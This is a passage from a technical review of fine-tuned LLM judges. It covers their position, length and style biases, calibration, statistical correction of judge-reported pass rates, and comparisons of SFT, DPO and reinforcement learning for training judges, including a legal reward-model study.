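A judge's position bias depends on its training data. Adding swapped copies of the training examples made JudgeLM more consistent, as described earlier. In the newer tests, Qwen3-8B got 86.4% of pairs right when the better answer came first, but only 47% right in both orders. Selene got 61% right in both orders, though its different base model may account for some of the difference. Scalar models avoid position bias by design.

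Large prompted models have also improved. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found almost no position bias in five of them. *Reliability without Validity* measured position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of wins for one position, and found values from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen3-8B. This measure misses reversals that cancel out because they favor each position equally often. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) counted every verdict that changed when the answers were swapped, and found 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76.2% for the older Llama3-8B-Instruct. A judge that picked at random would change its verdict 50% of the time.

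Length bias varies widely among fine-tuned judges, and scalar reward models have it too. The scalar Skywork model built on Qwen3-8B had a flip rate for length of 12.5%, compared with 41.2% for the prompted Qwen3-8B. Zhou and colleagues attribute the Skywork models' robustness to their large, carefully filtered training data. Another scalar model, built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was about as accurate as the Llama-based Skywork on the original pairs, but its flip rate for length was 38.2%.

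Formatting bias is harder to deal with. The Skywork model did no better on it than the prompted Qwen3-8B, and the seven scalar models had flip rates of 20% to 50%. *Judging the Judges* gave prompted judges pairs with identical content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the five judges chose Markdown 73–97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators. The sample is small, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the judges weren't just rewarding readability.

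Confident wording is particularly risky for the citation checker, since "Coffee prevents strokes" sounds more certain than the supported claim. When Zhou and colleagues made the worse answer more assertive, Selene changed 43.8% of its correct verdicts and the Llama-based Skywork only 6.3%. Both are built on Llama-3.1-8B but were trained on different data, so the gap doesn't show that scalar models like Skywork are inherently less biased. Zhou and colleagues also didn't test the base models of the fine-tuned judges, so their results don't show how much bias fine-tuning added or removed.

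To test for racial bias, they put a statement such as "I am black" before the better answer. This changed 18% to 55% of the scalar models' correct verdicts and 20% to 40% of the fine-tuned judges'. Some of these verdicts may have changed because the opening was odd rather than because it mentioned race. Repeating the test with a neutral but equally odd opening would help measure how many.

### Favouring its own style, or its teacher's

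A judge may also favour answers that resemble its own. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether a judge favours models trained on its answers. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate student model on each set of answers. The same three models then judged the students against one another.

The preference leakage score compares how often two judges favor their own students. Suppose GPT-4o prefers its own student to Gemini's in 60% of comparisons, while Gemini prefers GPT-4o's student in 40%. GPT-4o's figure is then 20% above the average of the two. The score is the mean of this excess for the two judges. With Qwen-2.5-14B as the student, it was 27.9% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 21.9% for Llama and Gemini, and 1.7% for GPT-4o and Llama. The calculation uses no human verdicts, so a score near zero may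 mean that the two judges are fair or that they have the same preferences.

The bias shrinks as the judge becomes less closely related to the model that wrote the training answers. For Mistral-7B models trained on answers from GPT-4o and Gemini, the bias score was 23.6% when GPT-4o and Gemini were also the judges, 8.9% with other judges from the same series, and 2.8% with judges from older series.

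Much of the effect seems to come from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges did about as well as chance at recognising their own students' answers, so they may favour a familiar style without identifying its source.

These judges were all prompted, not fine-tuned. The study did not test JudgeLM, which was trained on GPT-4's verdicts, or a Bradley-Terry model trained on GPT-4's preferences. Either might favour models trained on GPT-4's outputs. Fine-tuning on human labels avoids copying another model's preferences directly, though the base model may already be biased.

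Human labels can also reveal this bias. Li and colleagues used them to compare how often GPT-4 wrongly chose an answer from one of its student models with how often it wrongly rejected one. The difference was 17.8 percentage points. Changing the prompt did not reduce it (18.3 points), but adjusting the scores with a held-out set cut it to 7.3.

### Reward Auditor

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures changes in a reward model's confidence, because counting flipped verdicts misses cases where the model becomes much less sure but still chooses correctly. Suppose a model scores the better answer 2.0 and the worse one 0.5. Its confidence in the better answer, expressed as a Bradley-Terry probability, is σ(1.5) = 0.82. After translation, the scores are 1.2 and 0.9, so the verdict is the same but confidence falls to σ(0.3) = 0.57.

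Reward Auditor calculates this drop, Δ, for every pair in a test set. The effect size is the mean of Δ divided by its standard deviation. To test whether the mean drop could be due to chance, the method randomly reverses the signs of the drops B times and counts how many times, c, the test statistic is at least as large as the original. The p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1). A correction limits false alarms from testing many kinds of change at once.

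Five of the ten changes affect the prompt: emphasis marks, odd spacing around punctuation, a random username, an irrelevant web link and typing errors. The other five affect the answers: synonyms, extra length, Markdown, translation, and translation combined with a longer, structured layout. Zang and colleagues tested 26 models: 21 scalar models, two trained with DPO and three prompted judges.

On chat questions, only four models had no statistically significant drop under any change. Translation caused a significant drop in 22 models, synonyms in 20, Markdown in nine and extra length in four. This is consistent with the earlier results on length and formatting, because Reward Auditor changes both answers in a pair to test whether a model can still tell them apart, whereas Zhou and colleagues added the tempting feature only to the worse answer. The models were much steadier on maths and code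 than on chat and safety.

Two of the models allow a rough comparison on the same base:

| Effect size on chat | Synonyms | Translation | Extra length | Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (scalar) | 0.347 | 0.435 | −0.197 | −0.107 |
| Qwen3-8B (prompted judge) | 0.109 | 0.141 | 0.206 | 0.166 |

A negative value means that confidence rose. The scalar model was more sensitive to synonyms and translation, while the prompted judge was more sensitive to length and Markdown. The effect size is the mean drop divided by its standard deviation, so it doesn't show how large the drop was. A mean drop of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.04 gives the same 0.5 as a mean drop of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Zang and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits continuous scores better than pairwise verdicts, and they tested no fine-tuned judges.

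To test whether these weaknesses affect training, the researchers used ten of the reward models to train policies in clean and altered conditions. Policies trained with models that had larger confidence drops were harmed more by the alterations, with a rank correlation of −0.881. The researchers deliberately chose five low-risk and five high-risk models, which probably makes the correlation stronger than it would be among typical reward models.

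### Is a verdict with 80% confidence right 80% of the time?

A judge is calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence, and likewise at every other level. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts with 80% confidence and gets 70 right, then gives 100 with 95% confidence and gets 85 right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 10 points in both sets, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10. A judge with a low ECE can still be useless, since one that always reports 50% confidence and is right half the time has an ECE of zero.

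There are three common sources of a confidence figure, and each can mislead after fine-tuning.

The probability of the verdict token is the measure of a judge's confidence that takes the least computation. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) describes how ordinary fine-tuning often makes language models overconfident, even in wrong answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also found that instruction-tuned models were much worse calibrated than base models. Neither result is about judges specifically.

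Sampling several rationales shows whether the verdict depends on a particular line of reasoning. If eight out of ten end in "Yes", agreement is 80%, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points. All ten can also agree because they share the same mistake. Averaging over rationales improved selection in *Generative Verifiers*, but that doesn't show that the averaged scores are calibrated.

Bradley-Terry probabilities may be overconfident too. On the original pairs in Zhou and colleagues' test, the Llama-based Skywork model scored the better answer 9.15 points higher on average, a lead that corresponds to a probability of 99.99%. Yet the model was wrong on 17% of pairs. This suggests overconfidence but doesn't measure ECE, because a few very large leads can raise the average. Overconfidence would be consistent with the Bradley-Terry loss, which always falls as the preferred answer's lead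 widens.

None of these studies compares all three measures on the same fine-tuned judge, so developers have to check calibration on their own labels. Temperature scaling, a common fix that *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists among several, divides the judge's logits by a constant T chosen on labelled data. If verdicts with 95% confidence are right 85% of the time, T = 1.7 lowers that confidence to 85%. Dividing by T never changes which verdict is more probable, so it can't remove a preference for length or style.

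### How to check a judge

For the citation checker, a reasonable test would go as follows:

1. Draw about 400 claims at random from the search assistant's recent answers, and keep them out of training. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points.
2. Have two reviewers label every claim without seeing the judge's verdict. If they agree with each other on 88% of claims and the judge agrees with each of them on 87%, it is about as consistent as a third reviewer. Comparing the judge with a label the reviewers settled on together would make it look better, because such labels contain fewer mistakes.
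3. Run a pairwise judge in both orders. For a pointwise judge, change something that shouldn't matter, such as the formatting, and see whether the verdict changes.
4. Break the results down by length, subject, language and the model that wrote the answer. A group of 50 claims has a standard error of about 4 points, so small groups reveal only large differences.
5. Train a simple classifier on the judge's training data, using only features such as length and the number of words a claim shares with the passage. If it is nearly as accurate as the judge, the test may not require much understanding of the passage.

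A judge can pass every step and still report the wrong pass rate, because its two kinds of error rarely cancel exactly.

### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose the judge passes 90% of good citations and fails 80% of bad ones. These figures are its sensitivity and specificity. If half of the citations are good, it passes 0.5 × 0.90 of them correctly and 0.5 × 0.20 by mistake, and reports a pass rate of 55%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recover the true rate with a formula from medical testing:

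true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.55 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.50

This judge overestimates the share of good citations when the true share is below two thirds, and underestimates it when the true share is higher. If 90% are good, it reports 83%.

Developers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from human labels, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate θ as

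[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the reported rate on n citations, and q₁ and q₀ are the sensitivity and specificity, estimated from m₁ good and m₀ bad examples. With 10,000 verdicts and 200 human labels, split evenly between good and bad, the approximate 95% intervals in the example are:

| Estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | 55% ± 1.0 |
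| Judge's verdicts, corrected | 50% ± 7.1 |
| The 200 human labels alone | 50% ± 6.9 |
| Human labels and verdicts combined (PPI++) | 50% ± 5.0 |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest, but it excludes the true rate. The corrected interval is slightly wider than the one the developers would have gotten from the human labels alone. When half the answers are good and sensitivity equals specificity, both must exceed about 85% before the correction does better than human labels alone. None of the seven prompted judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

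PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, starts from the pass rate in the human labels and adjusts it:

θ = human rate + λ (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the labelled answers)

PPI++ sets the weight λ to minimise the variance, which gives about 0.71 here. It needs human labels from the same mix of answers as the verdicts. If the assistant improves until 70% of its citations are good, and the judge marks 69% as good, PPI++ with the old labels and the same λ gives 60%. The correction formula still gives 70%, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

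### When the correction breaks down

The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. If a judge passes 55% of good answers and fails 50% of bad ones, J is 0.05, and a one-point error in the reported rate moves the corrected rate by 20 points. At J = 0, the judge passes good and bad answers equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about the true rate.

A change in the error rates is harder to notice. Suppose a new version of the assistant writes more confidently, and the judge now fails only 70% of bad citations. The true pass rate is still 50%, but the judge passes 60%, and correcting this with the old specificity gives 57%. The developers would wrongly conclude that the assistant had improved by seven points. A judge biased towards length or style is especially prone to this, because models differ in how they write.

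Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how severe the problem can be. He compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, with Mistral Large as a prompted judge. The figures are Gemma's lead in percentage points:

| Subject | True lead | Uncorrected | Corrected with shared error rates | PPI++ with labels for each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
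| Maths | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |

In biology, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Correcting both with the same error rates made the comparison far less accurate than leaving it uncorrected, and the 95% interval (−49.3 to −19.4) excluded the true lead. PPI++ got the direction right, but its interval (+5.9 to +23.7) also missed the true value. In maths, the difference in J could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction still wrongly put Qwen ahead.

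Fiedler recommends reporting J with a confidence interval for each model, and weakening the conclusion if J is low or differs between models. So when the search assistant changes, its developers need to label some of the new version's citations before they can trust a corrected pass rate.

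## What do preference optimisation and reinforcement learning add?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows a judge only good judgements. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also shows it bad ones, while in reinforcement learning the judge writes its own judgements and is rewarded for those that reach the right verdict. Judges trained with either method have usually been more accurate than those trained with SFT alone, though few studies compared the methods using equal data and computation.

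### One pair, three ways to learn from it

A pair of answers from PandaLM's test set shows how the methods differ. The user wants study notes on the history of the USA. Answer 1 repeats a few vague sentences and dates the country's founding to 1775. Answer 2 lists 14 events with their dates. All three human annotators preferred answer 2. A similar pair in the training data might have reference scores of 3 and 8 out of 10.

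An SFT target might be "Answer 1 is vague and repeats itself, while answer 2 gives specific dates. Scores: 3, 8." The loss covers every token, so it penalises a judge that tends to write "Answer 2 names the key events", even if that judge would reach the same scores. SFT also doesn't train the judge on wrong judgements. Raising the probability of "3" lowers that of "5", but only after the correct rationale, so the judge never learns that "Both answers are accurate" is a bad way to begin.

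*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows an SFT judge making this mistake on the real pair. The judge scored both answers 5, described both as accurate, and then cited repetition as a flaw to explain the scores.

DPO trains on a good judgement y⁺ and a bad one y⁻ of the same input q. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a way to train language models on human preferences without reinforcement learning. The loss is

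L = −log σ(β [log (π(y⁺ | q) / π_ref(y⁺ | q)) − log (π(y⁻ | q) / π_ref(y⁻ | q))])

As with implicit rewards, π is the model in training and π_ref is the same model before training, so both ratios start at 1 and the loss starts at ln 2 = 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1, and training raises the log-probability of the 3-and-8 judgement by 5 and lowers that of the 5-and-5 judgement by 5. The difference between the two log-ratios is then 10, and the loss falls to −ln σ(0.1 × 10) = −ln σ(1) = 0.313.

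The loss would also be 0.313 if the log-probability of the good judgement fell by 5 and that of the bad one fell by 15. DPO can therefore make a good judgement less probable, as long as the bad one's log-probability falls further. Adding the SFT loss on the good judgement counteracts this.

*FairJudge* (2026) takes the good judgement in each pair from a stronger teacher and the bad one from the judge in training or a weaker judge. The judge could then lower its loss by copying the teacher's style, without getting better at choosing a verdict. This is less likely when both judgements come from the same model.

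Reinforcement learning needs no written target. The judge writes several judgements of the same pair, and a program scores each one. Chen and colleagues' reward has four parts, shown here for two possible judgements of the history notes:

| Part of the reward | Rule | Scores 2 and 9 | Scores 5 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 1 if the reasoning and scores are correctly marked | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ranking | 2 if the scores rank the answers correctly, otherwise −1.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 |
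| Closeness | 1 for the exact scores, or 0.6 for the right ranking with a total error of at most 2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Confidence | 0.2 for the right ranking with a gap at least as wide as the reference gap | 0.2 | 0 |
| Total | | 3.8 | −0.5 |

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each judgement's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of four judgements earn 3.8 and two earn −0.5, their scores become +1 and −1. Training then makes the tokens of the first two judgements more probable and those of the other two less probable. If all four earn the same reward, every score is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair.

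This reward does not depend on the rationale's content, so the judge can learn whatever reasoning leads to the right scores. However, a lucky guess with a bad argument also gets the same reward as a sound judgement.

### JudgeLRM: does SFT help less when judging takes reasoning?

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on JudgeLM's 100,000 GPT-4-labelled pairs, once with SFT and once with reinforcement learning alone. They then split PandaLM's human-labelled test set into five categories and estimated how many pairs in each required reasoning to judge. The results for the 7B model are F1 scores:

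| Category | Pairs that need reasoning | Untrained | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office software | 6.7% | 59.7 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Social and professional networks | 11.5% | 50.1 | 58.4 | 60.2 |
| Search and information | 18.5% | 44.1 | 58.1 | 60.4 |
| Everyday tasks | 24.2% | 57.2 | 60.8 | 65.0 |
| Entertainment and media | 28.7% | 57.0 | 62.5 | 67.0 |

SFT's gain over the untrained model shrinks by about 0.4 points for each percentage-point increase in the share of pairs that need reasoning. With only five categories, a trend this strong would appear by chance about one time in six. Reinforcement learning's lead over SFT tracks that share much more closely, growing from zero in office software to 4.5 points in entertainment.

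The measure of reasoning is less convincing. A language model rated each pair from 1 to 10 for the reasoning needed to judge it, and pairs rated 5 or higher counted as needing reasoning. The history notes got a 7. A pair of proposed solutions to x³ − 4x² + 6x − 24 = 0 got only a 3, because the rater said that checking them takes simple arithmetic. But the rater skipped that check and called x = 2 correct, when substituting it gives −20 and the only real solution is 4.

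Overall agreement with the labels was:

| Judge | JudgeLM's test (GPT-4 labels) | PandaLM's test (human labels) |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, SFT | 83.6% | 70.6% |
| 3B, reinforcement learning | 83.7% | 77.7% |
| 7B, SFT | 82.0% | 73.6% |
| 7B, reinforcement learning | 83.7% | 78.3% |

Reinforcement learning adds at most 1.7 points in agreement on the test that resembles the training data, but 4.7 to 7.1 points on PandaLM's test. The SFT judges may have learned more of GPT-4's habits, which would help them match GPT-4's labels but not human ones.

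The judges trained by reinforcement learning also reason before scoring, while the SFT judge's response to the history notes gives its scores before its explanation. Comparing them with an SFT judge that reasons first would show how much of the gain comes from the training method. Longer reasoning isn't enough by itself, since adding a reward for writing more than 120 tokens left the 7B judge's agreement at 78.3% and lowered its F1 score from 75.1 to 71.3.

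### The Salesforce judges: adding wrong judgements

Wang, Xu and colleagues at Salesforce (2025) compared SFT and DPO more closely in *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*. Llama-3.1-70B wrote 20 judgements for each training input. Judgements with the correct verdict became good examples and the rest became bad ones, so both came from the same model.

They used three kinds of pair, 680,000 in total:

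- 70% contained a rationale and a verdict.
- 15% contained only the verdict, because few of the tokens in a long rationale determine the outcome.
- 15% reversed the task. The judge read a correct judgement and had to reconstruct the answers it was about. The original answers were the good example, and a smaller model's reconstruction was the bad one.

The loss added SFT on the good example to DPO on the pair. An ablation with Llama-3.1-8B shows what each part contributes. The pairwise and classification figures are accuracy, and the last column is the correlation with reference ratings:

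| Training | Pairwise | Classification | Single ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 82.4% | 0.55 |
| SFT only | 73.2% | 82.8% | 0.66 |
| SFT and DPO, without verdict-only pairs | 76.3% | 84.3% | 0.68 |
| SFT and DPO, without reconstruction | 80.3% | 84.8% | 0.70 |
| SFT and DPO, all three kinds | 80.9% | 85.4% | 0.68 |

For pairwise judging, SFT alone adds 1.9 points and the full method adds 9.6. The verdict-only pairs account for 4.6 of those points, though they make up only 15% of the data. For single ratings, SFT provides nearly all the improvement. On most of the pairwise benchmarks, Wang and colleagues ran each judge in both answer orders and reported the better result, so the accuracy figures are somewhat inflated.

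DPO also requires more computation than SFT on the same inputs, because the model has to process the bad examples too. Its benefit seems to depend on the task, since the results differ between pairwise judging and ratings.

A judge trained this way can also be a good starting point for training a narrower judge. Wang and colleagues trained their 8B judge further on 12,500 pairs of factual and unfactual answers based on the same documents. Telling such answers apart is close to citation checking. The judge reached 55.6% on ContextualJudgeBench, a benchmark of answers that depend on supplied documents, while Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same pairs with the same method reached 45.2%.

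### Play or skip? SFT and DPO with and without reasoning

A rationale can be accurate and still support the wrong verdict. Ziabari, Chan and colleagues found this in *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment* (2026), where they built judges to predict whether a Netflix user would play something from a row of recommendations or skip the row. They had a language model argue for both outcomes using the same viewing history. One argument might cite the user's recent comedies and the other a longer history of dark dramas. After they removed every case in which either argument contained a factual error, 77% of the 1,246 cases remained.

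Filtering out false statements can't tell a judge which argument to believe. Ziabari and colleagues therefore used the argument for what the user really did as the good example in DPO, and the opposite argument as the bad one. SFT used only the good one. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with each method, with and without reasoning. The figures are relative gains in macro-F1 over the untrained model without reasoning, with the same format in training and use:

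| Training | Verdict only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.2% |
| SFT | 12.2% | 11.4% |
| DPO | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| SFT, then DPO | 30.6% | 32.2% |

DPO clearly beats SFT in both formats. The best judge matches Netflix's existing evaluation model, which relies on many hand-built features, to within 0.1%. Reasoning adds only 1.6 percentage points to the best result. Running SFT before DPO adds 8.6 points for judges that reason, compared with 2.2 for judges that don't.

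The large gain for verdict-only DPO is hard to explain by the negative examples. If "play" and "skip" are the only likely words, let Δ be the logit of the correct word minus that of the wrong one. The losses are then

SFT: −log σ(Δ)

DPO: −log σ(β(Δ − Δ_ref))

Both losses push Δ upwards, and specifying the wrong word adds no information when there are only two options. The gap between 12.2% and 28.4% probably comes from how strongly or how long each loss moved the model. After SFT, the judge still predicted "play" 1.8 times as often as "skip" on balanced data, so adjusting the decision threshold might have closed some of the gap without DPO.

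SFT on rationales can also make a judge dependent on writing them. When Ziabari and colleagues asked for only a verdict, their SFT judge did 15.8% worse than the untrained model, while the judge trained with SFT and then DPO on rationales did 25.7% better.

### Learning from a reviewer's reasons

All the rewards and most of the preference pairs so far depend on whether the verdict is right. For the history notes, a reviewer could also explain the choice, such as that answer 2 gives specific dates. Reinforcement learning with a verdict reward does not use this explanation and gives every token in a judgement the same credit. If the judge chooses a poor criterion but still gets the verdict right, training reinforces the criterion too.

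Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, use such sentences without making the judge copy them. The judge first writes a judgement without seeing the reviewer's reason. The same model then reads the reason and gives its own probabilities for every next token in that judgement. Training moves the judge's probabilities towards those of the informed copy:

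L = (1/T) Σₜ KL(π(· | sₜ) ‖ π(· | sₜ, z))

Here sₜ is the input and the judgement up to token t, and z is the reviewer's reason. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The loss is largest where the reason changes what the model would write next. In 102 judgements, the words that name and define criteria made up 16.7% of the tokens but accounted for 44.4% of the loss.

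The reviewer's reason can make the informed copy more or less certain about the next word. In one judgement, the reviewer wrote that an answer "correctly includes" something, and the informed copy gave "Correctness" a probability of 0.97 as the next criterion. In another, the judge gave "Originality" a probability of 0.83, but the reviewer cared about verifiable facts, and the informed copy spread its probability over "Correctness", "Fidelity" and other options.

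Hong and colleagues suspect that the first kind of change teaches the judge to memorise a particular word, while the second teaches it the idea behind the criterion. They therefore rank the tokens of each judgement by how much the reason reduces entropy, and drop the top 70% from the loss. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the results were:

| Test | Reinforcement learning | Self-distillation | Self-distillation with masking |
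|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (RM-Bench) | 74.1% | 76.7% | 80.5% |
| Factuality (RewardBench 2) | 71.8% | 78.5% | 79.2% |
| Focus (RewardBench 2) | 80.0% | 86.3% | 85.7% |
| Maths (RewardBench 2) | 87.4% | 81.4% | 84.2% |
| Safety (RewardBench 2) | 92.4% | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| Average of the two benchmarks | 80.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |

Written reasons help most when a judge has to decide what matters. In maths the criterion is obvious, and rewarding correct verdicts works at least as well. Without masking, self-distillation has no overall advantage at this size, though it leads by 1.6 points with a 4-billion-parameter model. Masking a random 70% of tokens gives 79.6%, so the choice of tokens matters. But 70% was the best of the shares tried on these same benchmarks, which may exaggerate the gain.

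The self-distilled judges used human explanations and the reinforcement learning judges didn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. It also lacks an SFT judge trained on the same explanations, which would be the simplest alternative for developers whose reviewers already write down their reasons.

### Choosing between two correct judgements

*Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares rationales without using any human explanation. Its method, DeCert, scores a rationale on soundness (whether its claims and inferences are valid), coverage (whether it addresses the important differences between the answers) and decision support (whether its findings justify the verdict). Language models do most of the checking. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three scores, so a very low score on one pulls it down sharply.

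One question asks how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Answer A says 6.62 hours, which is correct, and answer B says about five minutes. Two judgements both prefer A:

| Judgement | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the conversion error in B | 0.944 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Calls B's five minutes factually correct | 0.232 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.488 |

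DeCert's DPO pairs include judgements that both reach the correct verdict but differ in the quality of their rationales. A reward based only on the verdict would treat two such judgements alike, and rejection filtering would keep both as SFT targets. Sun and colleagues sampled eight judgements for each training case, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. If the verdicts differed, they paired the best judgement with the worst, always ranking correct verdicts above incorrect ones. If all the verdicts were correct, they paired the best and worst rationales, provided the scores differed by more than 0.25. This gave about 8,000 pairs, 3,000 of them with two correct verdicts. The best judgements also provided about 10,000 examples for a first stage of SFT.

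The results on HelpSteer3, the dataset that supplied the training pairs, show what each stage added:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy | Llama, both orders correct | Qwen3-8B, accuracy | Qwen, both orders correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 45.2% | 65.2% | 53.6% |
| SFT | 70.1% | 54.1% | 68.5% | 53.8% |
| SFT, then DPO | 73.0% | 60.0% | 71.5% | 62.9% |

SFT accounts for more than half of the gain in ordinary accuracy for both models. For consistent accuracy, it accounts for 8.9 points of Llama's 14.8-point gain but only 0.2 points of Qwen's 9.3-point gain. DPO made Qwen much less sensitive to the order of the answers, although the training data contained no copies of examples with the answers deliberately swapped.

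Sun and colleagues tested the rationale scores by training other judges on pairs chosen only by verdict. DeCert scored 3.7 points higher than these judges on RM-Bench with Llama and 2.7 points higher with Qwen. On JudgeBench it led by 3.5 and 3.7 points, or only 12 or 13 of the 350 pairs. The pairs with two correct verdicts also gave DeCert more training data, so a better control would add an equal number of randomly chosen correct judgements.

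The rationales improved more clearly. When Sun and colleagues changed an important fact in an answer, Llama's rationale reflected the change 88.9% of the time after training, up from 64.5% before. This shows that the rationale changes with the evidence, but not that it caused the verdict.

The scoring system has weaknesses. GPT-4o-mini lists the important differences for the coverage score, but in a test on 500 human-annotated cases it found only 29% of the issues that people had identified. The results also depend heavily on how the scores are combined. Llama's consistent accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 52.9% with the geometric mean to 43.0% with an ordinary average, which is lower than the 46.7% it reached without rationale pairs.

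### When is SFT enough?

SFT is often enough when the judge gives a short verdict on data like its training examples. It came within two points of reinforcement learning on JudgeLM's own test, and close to DPO for Salesforce's single ratings. The Netflix judges are an exception, though a better-tuned SFT judge might have done as well. The case for adding preference optimisation or reinforcement learning is stronger for pairwise judging and for new questions, where DPO also beat SFT by a wide margin in the maths experiments of Singh and colleagues.

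SFT is most useful as a first stage when the judge must write a rationale and doesn't yet do so reliably. It improved the Netflix judges that reasoned much more than those that didn't. Without SFT, Wu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter judge often failed to reach a verdict.

Developers can skip SFT if the starting model already follows the judging format. Chen and colleagues started reinforcement learning directly from chat models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and their reward penalised badly formatted output. This conflicts with Wu and colleagues' result, but the models, training data and rewards all differed. Neither result gives a general rule about model size.

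Most of these comparisons also give the longer method an advantage, because a judge trained with SFT and then DPO gets more training than one trained with SFT alone. None of the studies gave the SFT judge equal extra computation.

The citation checker's developers can move from SFT to DPO without new human labels. They can sample several judgements for each labelled claim and pair a correct one with an incorrect one. They should compare the resulting judge with an SFT judge trained for just as long.

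## How well do fine-tuned judges work in specialised fields?

Fine-tuned judges have matched prompted frontier models at checking facts extracted from medical trial reports, and have slightly outperformed one at applying written safety policies. They remain far behind on medical exam questions. The main recent studies in law, biomedicine, scientific review and content safety don't train a scalar reward model on the same data as their judges, so it is unclear which design works better in these fields.

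### Law: when should a model decline to answer?

Like the search assistant, a legal assistant that looks up passages before answering has to make only claims that the passages support. It also has to recognise when they don't settle the question. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) trained models to score answers on both requirements.

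The researchers started with 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, which experts had written along with reference answers. For each question, they built six sets of ten passages, and three of the sets included the passage that supported the answer. Four language models answered the question from each set, which gave 2,400 answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available model, labelled the answers, and no lawyer checked its labels. The labels recorded whether each answer attempted the question, kept to the passages, reached the right conclusion and included the essential conditions.

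The labels were used to build LegalRewardBench, a dataset of 1,220 pairs, each with a better and a worse response. In 78% of the pairs, one response answers the question and the other declines to, so the dataset mostly tests whether a judge can identify when declining is the better response.

Franzone and colleagues trained Ministral-8B on 940 of these pairs and 1,600 from ContextualJudgeBench, which covers general subjects:

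| Training | ContextualJudgeBench (373 test pairs) | LegalRewardBench (156 test pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 56.4% |
| SFT | 60.3% | 58.3% |
| DPO | 72.7% | 91.7% |

SFT added 3.5 and 1.9 points, and DPO added 15.9 and 35.3. SFT trained the model to write the preferred answer, such as "The provided context is insufficient to answer this question", rather than a verdict on that answer. The tests scored each answer by the probability the model assigned to the answer's words. The experiment therefore shows that learning to write good legal answers does little to help a model rank them by probability, which is what DPO trains it to do. It didn't test a judge that learns to read an answer and write "supported" or "unsupported".

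The settings also favoured DPO. Franzone and colleagues chose the learning rate and number of training passes based on DPO's accuracy on the ContextualJudgeBench test pairs, then used the same values for SFT. Their formula for the SFT loss includes the prompt, so much of the training may have gone into predicting passages and questions.

DPO's 91.7% also needs some caution, because answer length may have contributed to it. In the original pairs, a refusal had about 12 tokens and an unsupported answer about 104. If every token has a log-probability of −0.5, the refusal's total is −6 and the answer's is −52, whatever the passages contain. To make length less of a clue, Franzone and colleagues had Ministral-8B rewrite refusals and rejected answers to resemble good answers in length and structure. They also scored the legal answers by average log-probability per token. Training on the rewritten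 pairs instead of the originals raised accuracy from 66.0% to 84.9% on the development and test pairs combined.

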